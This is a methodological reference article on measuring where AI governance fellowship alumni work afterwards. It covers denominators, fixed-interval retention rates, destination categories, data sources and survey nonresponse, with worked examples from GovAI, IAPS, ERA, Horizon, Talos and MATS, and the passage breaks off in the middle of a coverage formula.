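# Tracking where AI governance fellowship alumni end up

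## What AI governance fellowships are and who wants to know where alumni go

AI governance is the work of deciding what rules and institutions should apply to artificial intelligence and making them work. Civil servants do it when they write regulations, legislative staff when they draft bills, and researchers at think tanks and universities when they study which rules would work. AI companies also employ people to write internal safety policies or deal with governments. An AI governance fellowship is a temporary programme, usually with a stipend or a salary, that prepares people for these jobs or places them in one for a while. The programmes below run from nine weeks to two years. Their organizers, funders, and applicants want to know what alumni do afterwards, as do critics who worry about the influence of AI companies on government.

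One bill illustrates the work of AI governance. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced at the end of June 2026 by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require companies that build the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches (Irwin, *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, 2026). Somebody has to decide what counts as a dangerous capability, draft the text, find out what companies already report, and later check whether they comply. ERA, an organisation in Cambridge, England, that runs one of the fellowships, divides the field roughly along these lines. Its governance track covers regulation, companies' own safety frameworks and international coordination. Its technical governance track covers the tools that rules depend on, such as audits, capability measurements and hardware-based ways to verify that a developer is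 keeping to an agreement.

Few people in government have both the time and the background for this. According to Irwin, no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI in October 2026, and Moran was about to hire the first. Technical knowledge in Congress comes mostly from committee staff. *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026) puts their number at just over half its early-1990s peak.

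In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Remco Zwetsloot, who directs the Horizon Institute for Public Service, recalled recruiting for a Washington think tank in 2019. Applicants who knew the technology but had no policy experience were a risky hire, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. A fellowship shifts that risk away from the employer, because the programme trains the newcomer and often pays the salary, and a future employer can see some of the fellow's finished work before offering a job.

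### Research fellowships and placement fellowships

In a research fellowship, fellows spend about three months on a supervised project. Four programmes come up repeatedly in discussions of the field:

- GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, started at Yale in 2016 and is now an independent think tank. Under GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, fellows work in Washington for three months on a $21,000 stipend. They spend two weeks exploring the field, settle on a proposal with a supervisor, and write anything from an op-ed to a journal article. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* is the London equivalent and pays £12,000.
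- ERA brings fellows to Cambridge for ten weeks to work on a project with a mentor. For the winter of 2027 ERA offers £10,000 plus travel costs and working-day meals.
- Pivotal runs nine weeks in London, in person, with an outside mentor and a cohort of about 25. The stipend is £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows.
- IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a think tank. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* describes three months that begin with two weeks in Washington, after which fellows stay there, move to the London office or work remotely. IAPS pays $18,000, or $24,000 to senior fellows, and pairs each one with a mentor.

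ERA and Pivotal also take people who do technical safety research, so an alumnus of either who ends up testing models at an AI company may never have meant to enter policy. Extensions also complicate tracking, because a fellow on one has a job of sorts, but the programme pays for it. ERA offers its strongest fellows funded positions of six months or more, Pivotal will support good projects for up to six months, and more than half of the most recent IAPS cohort stayed on for another four to twelve weeks.

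A placement fellowship puts the fellow to work in a government agency, a congressional office or a think tank. The best-known American example grew out of a programme at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* describes what fellows do in each setting. In an agency they analyse technology questions, edit policy documents and brief officials. In Congress they draft legislation, prepare hearings and build coalitions, usually on a range of issues beyond AI. At think tanks, junior fellows assist on existing projects and organize events, while experienced ones may lead research and brief policymakers.

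Zwetsloot ran that programme for one cycle inside Open Philanthropy and then set up Horizon as a separate nonprofit. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* reproduces Horizon's call for 2027. Fellows train remotely and part-time from January to March, spend April and May finding a host office with Horizon's help, and then work full-time in Washington for twelve months, or six if they are junior. The host office directs their work, and a second term is possible. Horizon pays junior fellows $78,000, fellows $130,000 and senior fellows at least $190,000.

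The nearest European counterpart is the Talos Network. About fifty people a year take its eight-week reading course and attend a one-week summit in Brussels. Talos then matches the strongest participants with paid six-month placements in think tanks, governments and international organisations. In EU Bubble Jobs' *Talos Network is hiring a Talos Fellow (Trainee)*, Talos tells candidates that anyone on the placement track who fails to secure a host will move to the training track. A person can therefore be a Talos alumnus without having done a placement.

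The two types overlap somewhat. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* offers projects other than traditional research, some of them pitched by outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute, and IAPS also has an applied track. But the fellows work on short projects under GovAI or IAPS and hold no post in the partner body, so this reference counts both tracks as research fellowships. Some people also do one type after the other. Open Philanthropy's announcement of its first class of fifteen fellows includes one who had already completed a research fellowship at GovAI. Both organisations could fairly list that person as an alumnus, so adding their lists together would count one career twice.

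Placement fellows hold policy jobs during the programme itself, so organizers can report a placement rate, the share of fellows who obtain a host office, before anyone has left. Research fellowships have no such figure, and their organizers must wait to see what people do next. A careless comparison of the two types treats jobs that a programme arranged and often paid for as equivalent to jobs that alumni found on the open market.

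### Who uses the records

Organizers use alumni outcomes first to decide whom to admit. Zwetsloot told the *Chronicle* that Horizon has to choose people who will accept public-sector salaries in the long run, and that paying fellows too much would attract people who won't. In 2023 most Horizon fellows had a base salary of $105,000. The 2027 rate is much higher, and the senior tier is new. Horizon can find out whether the better-paid fellows stay in government as long as earlier ones only by following both groups for years. Talos, which faces a similar choice, is starting a programme for people with ten or more years of experience, and acknowledges that it does not yet know whether they have more impact than junior fellows, or have it sooner.

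Alumni careers are the main evidence organizers can show funders who are deciding what to support. Talos built an appeal for €200,000 around its alumni record, and told donors that €20,000 would pay for a six-month junior placement and €50,000 for a twelve-month senior one. A reader replied that the appeal's list of uncertainties omitted the biggest one, which was whether Talos fellows do more to reduce existential risk from AI than the people who would otherwise have got the jobs. Donors can reasonably ask this, but they can't answer it by counting alumni in good posts.

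Funders also differ in what they count as success. Open Philanthropy said it wanted to help people gain experience of US policy work and test their fit for it. By that standard, an engineer who spends a year in a Senate office, dislikes it and returns to engineering has had a useful fellowship. A donor who wants more AI expertise in government would consider the same fellowship unsuccessful.

Applicants read alumni lists to decide where to apply, and organizers write them with applicants in mind. GovAI's page for its Washington fellowship lists the National Security Council, the Senate, several think tanks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as places where its "alumni, affiliates, and staff" have experience. Because the list combines these groups and the experience may well predate any fellowship, applicants can learn very little from it about their odds of getting such a job. Admission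 can also be very competitive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) announced a class chosen from 3,700 applicants for another AI policy fellowship. Such selectivity also makes alumni careers hard to interpret, since the people chosen would probably have done well elsewhere.

Journalists, public-interest groups and sometimes legislators look for conflicts of interest. They want to know whether someone who helped to write the rules for AI companies now works for one, or used to. The *Chronicle* asked Zwetsloot about past employment, since some Horizon fellows had come straight from large AI companies. Zwetsloot replied that former employees do not necessarily support their old employers, and that some are quite critical of them. That may well be right, but an outsider can check it only if the record includes jobs held before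 the fellowship, which an organizer interested in outcomes has little reason to collect. Some critics also ask who funds the fellows, so the record needs to show who paid each salary.

An alumnus's job can please one of these readers and alarm another. GovAI cites its alumni's jobs at AI companies to attract applicants, while a watchdog would start an inquiry with those same alumni.

### Four questions to keep apart

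Most arguments about fellowship alumni run together questions that need different evidence. This reference treats them separately:

- Where did alumni go? The answer is a destination: the kind of employer and role that a person holds at a stated time after the fellowship. Public profiles and a short survey will usually supply it, at least for the people who can be found.
- Did they stay? This needs a second look at the same people later on. The result is a retention rate, the share of alumni who work in a stated field at a stated time. People leave for reasons unconnected with the fellowship. The majority party hires most committee staff in Congress, for instance, so an alumnus on a House committee may lose the job when control of the chamber changes, as it is due to in January 2027.
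- Did the fellowship cause it? Here the comparison is with the counterfactual, meaning what the same people would have done without the fellowship. Nobody can observe that directly. An evaluator has to estimate it, for example by following applicants who narrowly missed a place.
- Did they change any policy? This is about a law, a rule or a decision, and whether it would have come out differently without the alumnus. Job titles are almost no help. The evidence lies in drafts, dates and the recollections of other people in the room.

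The answers can differ widely, as this invented career shows. Leila is a chip designer who wants to work on export controls, the rules that limit which countries can buy advanced chips. She does a three-month research fellowship and writes a paper on the subject. She then wins a placement fellowship and spends a year in an office at the Department of Commerce, which hires her afterward. Two years later, she takes a policy role at an AI developer.

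One year after the placement she works in government, and three years after it she works at an AI company, so her recorded destination depends on when someone checks. She has worked on AI policy throughout, so a programme that measures retention in AI policy will count her, while one that measures retention in public service will not. Both programmes can list her, and a watchdog will want to know whether her new employer had business before her old office.

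If a think tank had offered Leila a job on export controls a month before the research fellowship began, she would have entered the field at about the same time even without the fellowships. They might still have steered her towards government, which could matter a good deal, but they would not have caused her move from chip design to policy. It is hard to say which of the two programmes would deserve credit for steering her, and Leila may not know either.

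She drafted a paragraph in a new export rule that requires sellers to report certain large orders, and the department published it. Her supervisor had circulated a memo proposing the same requirement before she arrived, but her version was clearer and perhaps closed a loophole. She had some effect on the rule, but it would be a considerable stretch to say that it exists because of her.

If the think tank had never made Leila an offer, the estimated effect of the fellowships on her career would be much larger, since without them she might still be designing chips, but her entry in an alumni directory would be the same.

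## Deciding whom to count and how to classify their jobs

To turn a directory of alumni like Leila into a percentage, a record-keeper has to decide which alumni to include in the denominator and which jobs count as being in the field. Either decision can change the result by tens of percentage points, even if no one changes jobs.

### Whom to count

The widest denominator is everyone the programme admitted. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI, used this denominator in *2022 AI alignment course impact*. It had offered 342 people a place on a 2022 course about making AI systems safe. In early 2024 it searched their online profiles and sent out a survey, and concluded that 123 of them, or 36%, were working more or less full-time on AI safety. BlueDot had little choice of denominator, since it did not reliably know who attended the sessions in 2022. But if 200 people had finished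 the course, including all 123, BlueDot could have counted only those who finished and reported 62% for the same careers.

People often drop out for reasons connected with where they end up, such as taking a job in a ministry or finding policy work dull, and a count of finishers omits them. That count still makes sense to an applicant who is sure of finishing. Dropouts are probably rare in a paid three-month fellowship and much more common in an unpaid reading course, so whether to count them matters most for programmes like BlueDot's. An organizer could publish figures for both finishers and everyone who started by adding one line.

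Even the number of fellows can be unclear. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the director counts 74 people in that year's full-time fellowship, while the training chapter reports 81 seasonal fellows. Perhaps the other seven were part-time. Anyone calculating a rate has to choose one of these numbers as the denominator.

Some organizers list successful alumni without reporting what share of all alumni succeeded. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* mentions more than 200 past fellows and names 27 who work on risks from the most advanced AI. The list shows that some ERA fellows get such jobs, but readers cannot infer that 13% do, because ERA presents the 27 as a selection.

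### Giving everyone the same amount of time

A retention rate also needs a fixed interval, t, between the end of the fellowship and the moment of counting. With t set at one year, say, the rate is

R(t) = N(t) / A(t)

where A(t) is the number of alumni whose fellowship ended at least t ago, and N(t) is the number of those same people who were working in the field when t had passed since their own end date. Someone who finished four months ago is in neither number. Someone who finished three years ago counts according to what they were doing at the one-year mark, whatever they do now.

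Many published rates divide everyone now in the field by everyone who ever took part. In a fast-growing programme, this raises the rate because most alumni have only just finished and have had little time to leave the field. GovAI's fellowship grew from 36 people in 2024 to 81 in 2025, and GovAI planned for about 100 in 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of every cohort are in the field just after the fellowship, 70% a year later and 50% two years later. A count taken as the 2026 fellows finish would include 90 of the 100, about 57 of the 81 and 18 of the 36, for a total of 165 out of 217 people, or 76%.

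A shrinking programme with the same three cohort sizes in reverse order would report 64%, although both programmes have a one-year rate of 70% and a two-year rate of 50%. The growing programme's pooled figure would also start to fall as soon as its cohorts stopped growing, and its organizers might waste time looking for the cause.

People also make the opposite mistake. Dividing the 82 people who were in the field at one year by all 217 alumni gives 38%, which is too low because the 217 include the 2026 fellows, who have not yet reached the one-year mark.

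GovAI reports that about 60% of alumni have a longer-term AI governance role a year after finishing. It wrote this at the start of 2026, so the figure cannot include any 2025 fellows, only the smaller cohorts before them. *Where do AI safety fellows go*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong of 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, does not measure outcomes at a set time after the fellowship. It reports that about 80% of alumni are in AI safety, a figure its author calls directional. The 647 profiles include current participants as well as alumni. If the 80% figure does too, it is too high, because people on a fellowship are in the field by definition.

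Extensions make a fellowship's end date unclear, so the simplest rule is to start counting when the programme stops paying the fellow. The Council of Graduate Schools surveys American PhD holders 3, 8 and 15 years after graduation (Collins, Layton and colleagues, 2025, *Making strides in doctoral-level career outcomes reporting*). Most AI governance fellowships are too new for that schedule, and one, three and five years would be more realistic.

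### What a placement rate measures

The placement rate is simpler to calculate. It is the number of fellows who obtain a host office divided by the number who sought one. PCDN's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a job-board copy of an earlier call for applications, gives Horizon's rate as 100% for previous cohorts, and the 2027 call, which Binghamton University reproduced, gives it as "nearly 100%".

The host office, though, decides only whether to accept someone whom Horizon has trained and will pay. Supervision still takes staff time, so offices do not accept just anyone, and Horizon reports that most fellows receive several offers. A high placement rate is therefore decent evidence that offices want fellows when Horizon pays for them. Staying on after the placement is harder, because the office has to find the money and the fellow has to accept a government salary. Even a 100% placement rate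 does not show whether fellows remain in policy work after their placements end.

The placement rate also depends on the denominator. Talos moves unmatched fellows to another track. An organizer who did this and calculated the rate only for fellows still on the placement track would report 100% every year.

The National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE), which sets American standards for reporting what graduates do next, rejects the term "placement rate". NACE's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls it a misnomer because universities do not place their graduates in jobs. Placement fellowships do place people in jobs, so the term is accurate for them, but only for the period of the fellowship.

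Many American law schools paid for jobs for their own new graduates and counted those jobs in their employment rates. NALP (2015), an association that collects law graduates' employment data, estimated that the practice had added three to four percentage points to the overall employment rate since 2011. NALP did not know what those graduates would otherwise have done, but it doubted that all of them would have been unemployed.

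Starting with the class of 2015, the law schools' accreditor made them report jobs they funded themselves in a separate category. Schools could call such a job long-term only if they expected it to last at least a year and it paid at least $40,000. In *Changes in Reporting and Classifying of Law-School-Funded Positions*, Organ compared that class with the one before. Full-time, long-term lawyer jobs funded by schools fell from 831 to 398, while short-term ones rose from 184 to 277. At Emory, the long-term count fell from 52 to zero. Organ thinks the most likely reason for the drop is that many of the jobs had paid less than $40,000, but also suspects that some schools saw less reason to fund them under the new rules. At 11 of the 25 schools with the most such jobs, the combined count fell only from 224 to 202.

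Fellowship organizers could easily adopt the same remedy by recording who pays for each job and reporting programme-funded jobs on a separate line. They would need to agree on what counts as programme-funded, which may take a while. NALP and the accreditor used different definitions of a school-funded job until the class of 2025, according to NALP's *Class of 2025 Cover Letter*.

### Sorting destinations

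Universities have spent a decade or so building schemes to classify the careers of PhD graduates. Collins and colleagues reviewed thirteen of these and found that no two had fully equivalent categories, which makes it hard to compare universities' figures. Fellowship organizers will have the same problem unless they agree on one list of categories. The following list should cover nearly all alumni.

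| Destination | Who belongs there |
|---|---|
| Government | Staff of national, state or local government, legislatures, regulators and public AI institutes; also EU institutions, since they make binding law |
| Intergovernmental body | Staff of UN agencies, the OECD and similar bodies |
| Think tank or nonprofit | Staff of research and advocacy organisations that companies do not control |
| Company policy role | Members of an AI company's policy, governance or government-affairs team |
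| Company safety research | People who test models or make them safer inside an AI company |
| Other company work | Anyone else at an AI company, such as engineers, product managers and sales staff |
| Trade body or lobbying firm | Staff of organisations that companies control, or hire to represent them |
| Academia | University staff and research students |
| Another fellowship | People on a further temporary training programme |
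| Outside the field | Everyone with another employer or occupation, including people known to be job-hunting or caring for family |
| Unknown | People for whom nobody has current information |

Each person's record needs a yes-or-no entry, separate from the destination, for whether they work mainly on AI governance. The table sorts people mostly by employer, and many government and university staff do not work on AI. Recording both entries makes it possible to calculate one retention rate for public service and another for AI policy.

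NACE would object to the yes-or-no entry. Its standards exclude judgements about whether a graduate's job relates to the degree, on the grounds that they are open to interpretation and that graduates' choices deserve respect. That makes sense for universities, which prepare people for many fields, but an AI governance fellowship exists to bring people into one. Its organizers therefore have to make this judgement, but they can publish the rule they used.

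Two people using the same list may classify the same job differently, especially when the categories are specific. *Applying inter-rater reliability to improve consistency in classifying PhD career outcomes* (Stayart, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) tested a scheme with three levels: the employer's sector, the general type of career and the specific job function. Six coders independently classified 572 PhD alumni. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and set 0.70 as the minimum. The coders scored 0.83 on sector, 0.70 on career type and 0.62 on job function, where all six agreed on only 36% of the records. After the team rewrote its instructions, eight coders classified another 219 alumni and scored 0.90, 0.73 and 0.69.

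A stranger can probably tell government jobs from academic ones without much help. Trained coders disagreed most about whether a company job was policy, safety research or other work, which requires a judgement about the job's function. Two people should code those company records independently, using written rules with examples. Coders in the second round took about 1 minute 40 seconds per record, so someone with job titles and profile links to hand could classify 200 alumni in under six hours.

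Many alumni have two or three roles. NACE counts each person once in its overall figures, and the natural rule is to use the role that takes up the most time. The others should go in a second column, as they do in the database in *From goal to outcome*, a long-running study of biomedical PhD careers.

Further fellowships need their own category because so many people do one. In *Where do AI safety fellows go*, 72 of the 647 people (11%) went on to another programme, and for ERA it was 17 of 84 (20%). A second fellowship may be a good step, but the person is still in funded training. If an organizer counts it as a job in the field, the reported retention rate will depend partly on how many fellowships exist. Stayart and colleagues similarly suggest recording the career type of scientists on the best-known American science policy fellowship as further training.

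### Hard cases

Nonprofits that take money from industry cause the most disagreement about classification. The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that the largest AI developers set up to work on safety. A coder going by legal form would put its staff under nonprofits, but GovAI's annual report lists it under industry, beside Google DeepMind and Anthropic. GovAI's choice seems right. The useful test is who controls the organisation. If member companies choose the board, it is a trade body, however good its research. A think tank that takes some company donations but runs itself stays in the nonprofit category, with a note about the funding.

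On a secondment, an employer lends a member of staff to another organisation. GovAI has lent researchers to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and to the OECD. Secondees work at the host organisation but remain employees of the think tank, and they probably return to it afterwards. Coding them by their permanent employer avoids overstating the number of alumni hired by governments. But anyone checking for conflicts of interest will want to know which office they worked in, so the host belongs in the second column.

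A doctoral student writing a thesis on AI policy goes under academia, and the yes-or-no entry is yes. Organizers count such students differently. GovAI lists graduate education among the outcomes for the roughly 40% of alumni who are not in a longer-term AI governance role. Horizon, in the notice that PCDN copied, combines graduate programmes with policy jobs to reach 100%. The same student could therefore lower GovAI's placement figure and raise Horizon's.

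The same goes for safety research. GovAI classes AI safety in general as another field, so an alumnus who joins a company's safety team lowers GovAI's retention rate, while the LessWrong analysis would count that person as a success. GovAI's 60% and the LessWrong analysis's 80% therefore measure different things, and the gap is not evidence that one group of alumni is more committed.

Some alumni take government jobs unrelated to AI, such as in transport or veterans' affairs. These jobs belong under government, with "no" for AI governance. Labeling them "outside the field" would lose the fact that these alumni stayed in public service, which some funders care about. These alumni may also move to an AI post later, and an office with no AI specialist may well turn to them with questions about AI.

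### The IAPS cohort of 2024

IAPS ran its first fellowship in 2024 with twelve people and published what each was doing or planning to do next. By the rules above, six went to think tanks or nonprofits. One each went to government, an intergovernmental body, academia, another fellowship and other company work, and the last is classified as unknown.

Several of these classifications are debatable. The person classed as an academic is a research affiliate at Oxford, but the same notice describes them as a current adviser to a British ministry, so another coder might choose government. The company employee manages technical programmes in a "responsible AI" team, and a fuller job description might show that this is a policy role. One of the six people at think tanks is a non-resident fellow, which is an affiliation and not a training programme, and also has work lined up at a university. The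 person classed as unknown had announced only a plan to look for a role in UK AI policy.

How many of the twelve stayed in the field depends on which jobs count as part of it. In this table, each row includes everyone in the row above it.

| Who counts as "in the field" | People | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Those who have started or accepted a job mainly on AI governance, with no degree or second role alongside | 4 | 33% |
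| Adding those who combine AI governance work with a degree or with other roles in the field | 7 | 58% |
| Adding doctoral research and a further fellowship on AI policy | 8 | 67% |
| Adding a job at an AI nonprofit that starts only after a degree | 9 | 75% |
| Adding responsible-AI work at a company | 10 | 83% |
| Adding a part-time AI policy role beside a main job in another field | 11 | 92% |
| Adding an intention to find a job in AI policy | 12 | 100% |

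The strict definition gives 33%, and a loose one that accepts any definite activity in the field gives 92%. Any of the definitions in the table can be used honestly. The strict one is too harsh for a count made within months of the fellowship, when people are still finishing degrees. A funder who wants to know how many trained people the field has gained might reasonably use the fourth or fifth row. With only twelve people, each borderline decision changes the result by about eight percentage points.

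The word "stayed" fits at least three of the twelve, who continued in a post or degree they already had. Such cases will matter more as IAPS recruits experienced people. Among the 28 in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, one was working on national security policy at the UK AI Security Institute and another had helped set up its Australian counterpart. The record should note whether each person was already in the field on arrival. BlueDot did this for its course and found that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety when it admitted them.

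Recorded destinations also go out of date quickly. IAPS now reports that the Oxford affiliate has co-founded an AI security organisation and is studying for a doctorate in computer science. ERA's alumni page lists one person at GovAI, while a profile higher on the same page lists her at Microsoft. A date beside each entry would show which job is current.

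## Collecting career data and handling the people who cannot be found

A tracker's coverage is the share of all alumni for whom it has any career data. Universities often publish this as the "knowledge rate". Providence College's *Graduate First Destination Outcomes* gives a knowledge rate of 65%, because the college verified what 192 of its 294 graduates were doing. Only 66 of them had answered the college's survey, and staff found the other 126 through LinkedIn and similar sources. The survey alone would have given coverage of 22%.

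*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 AI programmes, including ERA, Talos, Horizon and BlueDot, and found that only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

### Where to look

Six sources cover most of what an organizer or an outside researcher can hope to learn.

| Source | What it captures | Whom or what it misses | Keeping it current |
|---|---|---|---|
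| Alumni survey | Actual duties, who pays the salary, plans, opinions of the fellowship | Everyone who does not reply | A yearly round with several reminders |
| LinkedIn profiles | Employers, titles and dates, including jobs before the fellowship | People with no profile or an old one | A few minutes per person per year |
| Staff pages | An employer's confirmation that someone works there now | Most civil servants, many junior staff, all past jobs | Quick, if the employer is already known |
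| Author affiliations on papers | A dated employer for each publication | Anyone who does not publish | Cheap once someone has matched names to authors |
| Congressional payroll records | Name, title and pay of House and Senate staff | Everyone outside Congress, and fellows paid by an outside body | A name search a few times a year |
| Organizer's own database | The full list of fellows, their start and end dates, contact details | Whatever alumni have not reported | Regular staff time |

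A survey is the best way to find out whether someone works mainly on AI governance. A LinkedIn entry that reads "policy adviser" at a ministry doesn't show this, but the adviser can answer in one line. Five questions are enough for tracking: employer, role, start date, who pays the salary, and roughly how much of the work concerns AI. If organizers add twenty questions about the quality of the seminars, fewer alumni will probably answer these five.

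Collecting data from LinkedIn requires no effort from alumni, but its coverage is uneven. Boise State's *Alumni Outcomes Project* reports that Lightcast, a labour-market data company hired by the university, found 43.6% of living graduates by matching them to public profiles, job postings and government data. Lightcast found far fewer of those who had graduated long ago, and it found engineering and business graduates more often than those from education and health sciences. The university attributes the difference between fields to teachers and nurses relying on certificates to get work, while engineers advertise themselves online.

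Something similar probably applies to AI governance. Think-tank researchers have good reason to keep a public profile, but civil servants may not bother and intelligence analysts may have been told not to. A tracker built only on LinkedIn would then undercount alumni in government, the destination many funders care about most.

Affiliations on papers are useful because the author states them at a known date, but they are poor evidence for people who publish once and then stop. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, used them to follow researchers from universities into companies. They collected 786,118 AI papers and found 1.17 million apparent authors, a number they considered implausible. Only 294,000 had more than one paper, so the team based most of its analysis on people whose publications it could follow over five years. That restriction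 makes sense for a study of scientists, but it would exclude most of the alumni an AI governance programme hopes to produce, such as a fellow who writes one paper during the programme and then joins a ministry.

Congressional payroll records are narrower and more reliable. The House publishes staff names, titles and pay every quarter, and the Senate does so twice a year. Horizon pays its fellows, so they should not appear during their placements. If a former fellow's name appears later, the office has almost certainly hired that person with its own money. The records don't show which issues a legislative assistant handles, and common names produce false matches, so someone has to check each match. Lobbying disclosures can help track the few alumni who become registered lobbyists.

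An organizer's own database is most useful for its full list of fellows, the denominator for any career statistics. Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct that list from pages such as ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, which gives names, projects and short biographies for a whole cohort. With the list, a researcher can search for each fellow by name and know who is still missing, whereas searching LinkedIn for the fellowship's name finds only the people who chose to mention it.

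The sensible procedure that takes the least time is to start with the list of fellows, look up everyone's profile, check doubtful cases against staff pages and payroll records, and write personally to anyone whose current job is still unclear. Looking up 200 profiles at five minutes each takes about 17 hours a year, which most organizers can spare.

### Clay's 647 profiles

Christopher Clay's LessWrong analysis of 647 LinkedIn profiles covers GovAI, IAPS, Talos, ERA and Pivotal. It also covers Apart Labs, PIBBS and MATS, which mainly train technical researchers, and Tarbell, which trains journalists. MATS is by far the largest, with about 120 fellows in a recent cohort.

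Clay wanted to know how often people go from one fellowship to another. The table gives the results for the five programmes closest to AI governance and the total for all nine.

| Programme | Profiles | Earlier fellowship | Later fellowship | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) | 24 (20.3%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) | 25 (29.8%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) | 17 (25.4%) |
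| Talos | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) | 20 (32.3%) |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 0 | 4 (33.3%) |
| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) | 139 (21.5%) |

Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to do another fellowship. Several readers disagreed. One argued that some people need three months of paid training to change careers and others need six, so a second fellowship may be worth paying for. This can't be settled from the data, which don't show whether the second fellowship led to jobs that fellows would not have got after only the first.

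ERA has the clearest pattern. Its fellows were about twice as likely to do a later fellowship as an earlier one, and Clay concluded that ERA feeds people into other programmes. MATS has the opposite pattern. Of its 218 people, 33 came from an earlier fellowship and 15 went on to a later one. The numbers are small enough that chance may explain part of the difference between ERA and GovAI, and the IAPS percentages are based on four people. The 12.4% is probably too low, since Clay expects people to leave their less competitive fellowships off their profiles.

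GovAI has the most connections with other governance programmes. Clay counted 13 direct moves, in either direction, between GovAI and ERA, 9 with IAPS, 7 with Talos and 4 with Pivotal. An organizer who sees many alumni at GovAI should therefore check whether they are staff or fellows there.

The profile counts for the nine programmes add up to 665, 18 more than the stated total of 647. Clay probably counted some people who had attended two of the programmes under both, but it can't have done this for everyone. Six of Clay's ten strongest pairings are between two of the nine programmes, and those six alone contain 43 links. If everyone had been counted under every programme they attended, the excess should have been at least 43. IAPS also has 9 links with GovAI, although only 4 of its 12 profiles list any other fellowship. Perhaps Clay filed most people under a single programme, so that some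 IAPS alumni appear only in GovAI's row. In that case the total is sound, but the percentages for small programmes could be far off.

Clay's best-known result, that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety, is less reliable than the counts of fellowships. Clay produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the job data and judging by eye who worked in AI safety, without a formal definition of the field. Most of those counted as working in the field were at nonprofits. Clay separately estimated that 4.5% of fellows worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

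Clay also estimated that the profiles represent between a third and a half of all alumni. The programmes' own totals are consistent with this. MATS reported 446 fellows when it was recruiting for the summer of 2026, and Clay's 218 MATS profiles are 49% of that. ERA has supported more than 200 people, so Clay's 84 ERA profiles cover less than 42%. Both programmes may have grown since Clay collected the profiles, so coverage at the time may have been a little higher.

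Including the missing half or more of alumni could raise or lower the 80%. One reader suggested that people who leave the field stop mentioning a fellowship their new colleagues have never heard of, while some senior people remove it to avoid unwanted messages. The reader thought the first was more common, which seems right and would mean that 80% is too high. Discretion among government staff would make it too low. Nobody can tell from the profiles which effect is larger.

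### Who answers a survey

Surveys have the same problem in a different form, and MATS is an unusually good example because it has published so much of its data. MATS trains mostly technical researchers, so its results are of little use for understanding AI governance careers, but its difficulties with alumni data are general.

In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni of the first eight MATS cohorts answered its survey, about 28% of the 446 fellows MATS reported soon afterwards. The survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that the replies come disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni.

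Coverage also varied between cohorts. The MATS analysis used only the 106 replies from the fourth cohort onwards. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* has a separate tracker of what fellows have published. If that tracker lists everyone in the cohorts it covers, the survey's response rate was 20% in the fifth cohort, 31% in the sixth, 41% in the seventh and 34% in the eighth.

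The tracker also provides a check on the survey, because it does not depend on people replying. All ten respondents from the fifth cohort said they had published something since the fellowship, but the tracker has publications for only 33 of that cohort's 51 people, or 65%. If the ten were a random sample of the cohort, the chance that all of them would be among those 33 is below 1%. Respondents may have counted work that the tracker left out, so the real gap could be smaller. In the sixth and seventh cohorts the two sources nearly agree, with 74% against 76% and 73% against 77%. The survey seems to have been badly skewed for the oldest cohort and much less so for the next two, at least on publications. An organizer can run the same check whenever one outcome is public for everybody.

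The tracker's newest cohort, the ninth, can't be compared with the older ones because its members had had about six months to publish, compared with roughly two years for the sixth cohort. Only 12 of the 87 people in the ninth cohort had published.

Other parts of the MATS analysis are not safe to use. The table of results by cohort implies that 101 of the 106 respondents worked at AI safety organisations and 86 at leading AI companies. The groups could overlap, but it is hard to believe that four in five respondents worked at a handful of companies. The text also gives a range of 50% to 80% or more for AI safety organisations, while no cohort in the table is below 83%. A coding error seems likely. MATS also counted blank answers as "no", which lowers some rates, while voluntary response raises others.

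MATS's own published report on an earlier survey is more careful. In 2024, 72 alumni of its first four programmes replied, a response rate of 46%. MATS found that 78% of them were working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, with 49% in jobs or internships and 29% doing independent research. One respondent (1.4%) was working on making AI more capable.

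MATS originally put the share doing capabilities work at 7%, or five people, and then corrected it. Two of the five had not finished the programme early enough to be included. Two others first answered in September 2024, after MATS had stopped collecting replies for its statistics. MATS reasonably left them out, because other alumni had also answered late and adding only these two would have distorted the rate. Still, two of the three eligible people doing capabilities work replied late, which is a little worrying. People who need several reminders may be more like those who never reply than prompt respondents are, so it is worth recording the date of each answer and comparing early replies with late ones.

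### How far off the figure could be

It is possible to calculate how much the missing people could change a result without knowing anything about them. Suppose a tracker has coverage c, and that a share p of the people it found work in the field. Let q be the share of missing people who work in the field. The true rate R for all alumni is then

R = cp + (1 − c)q

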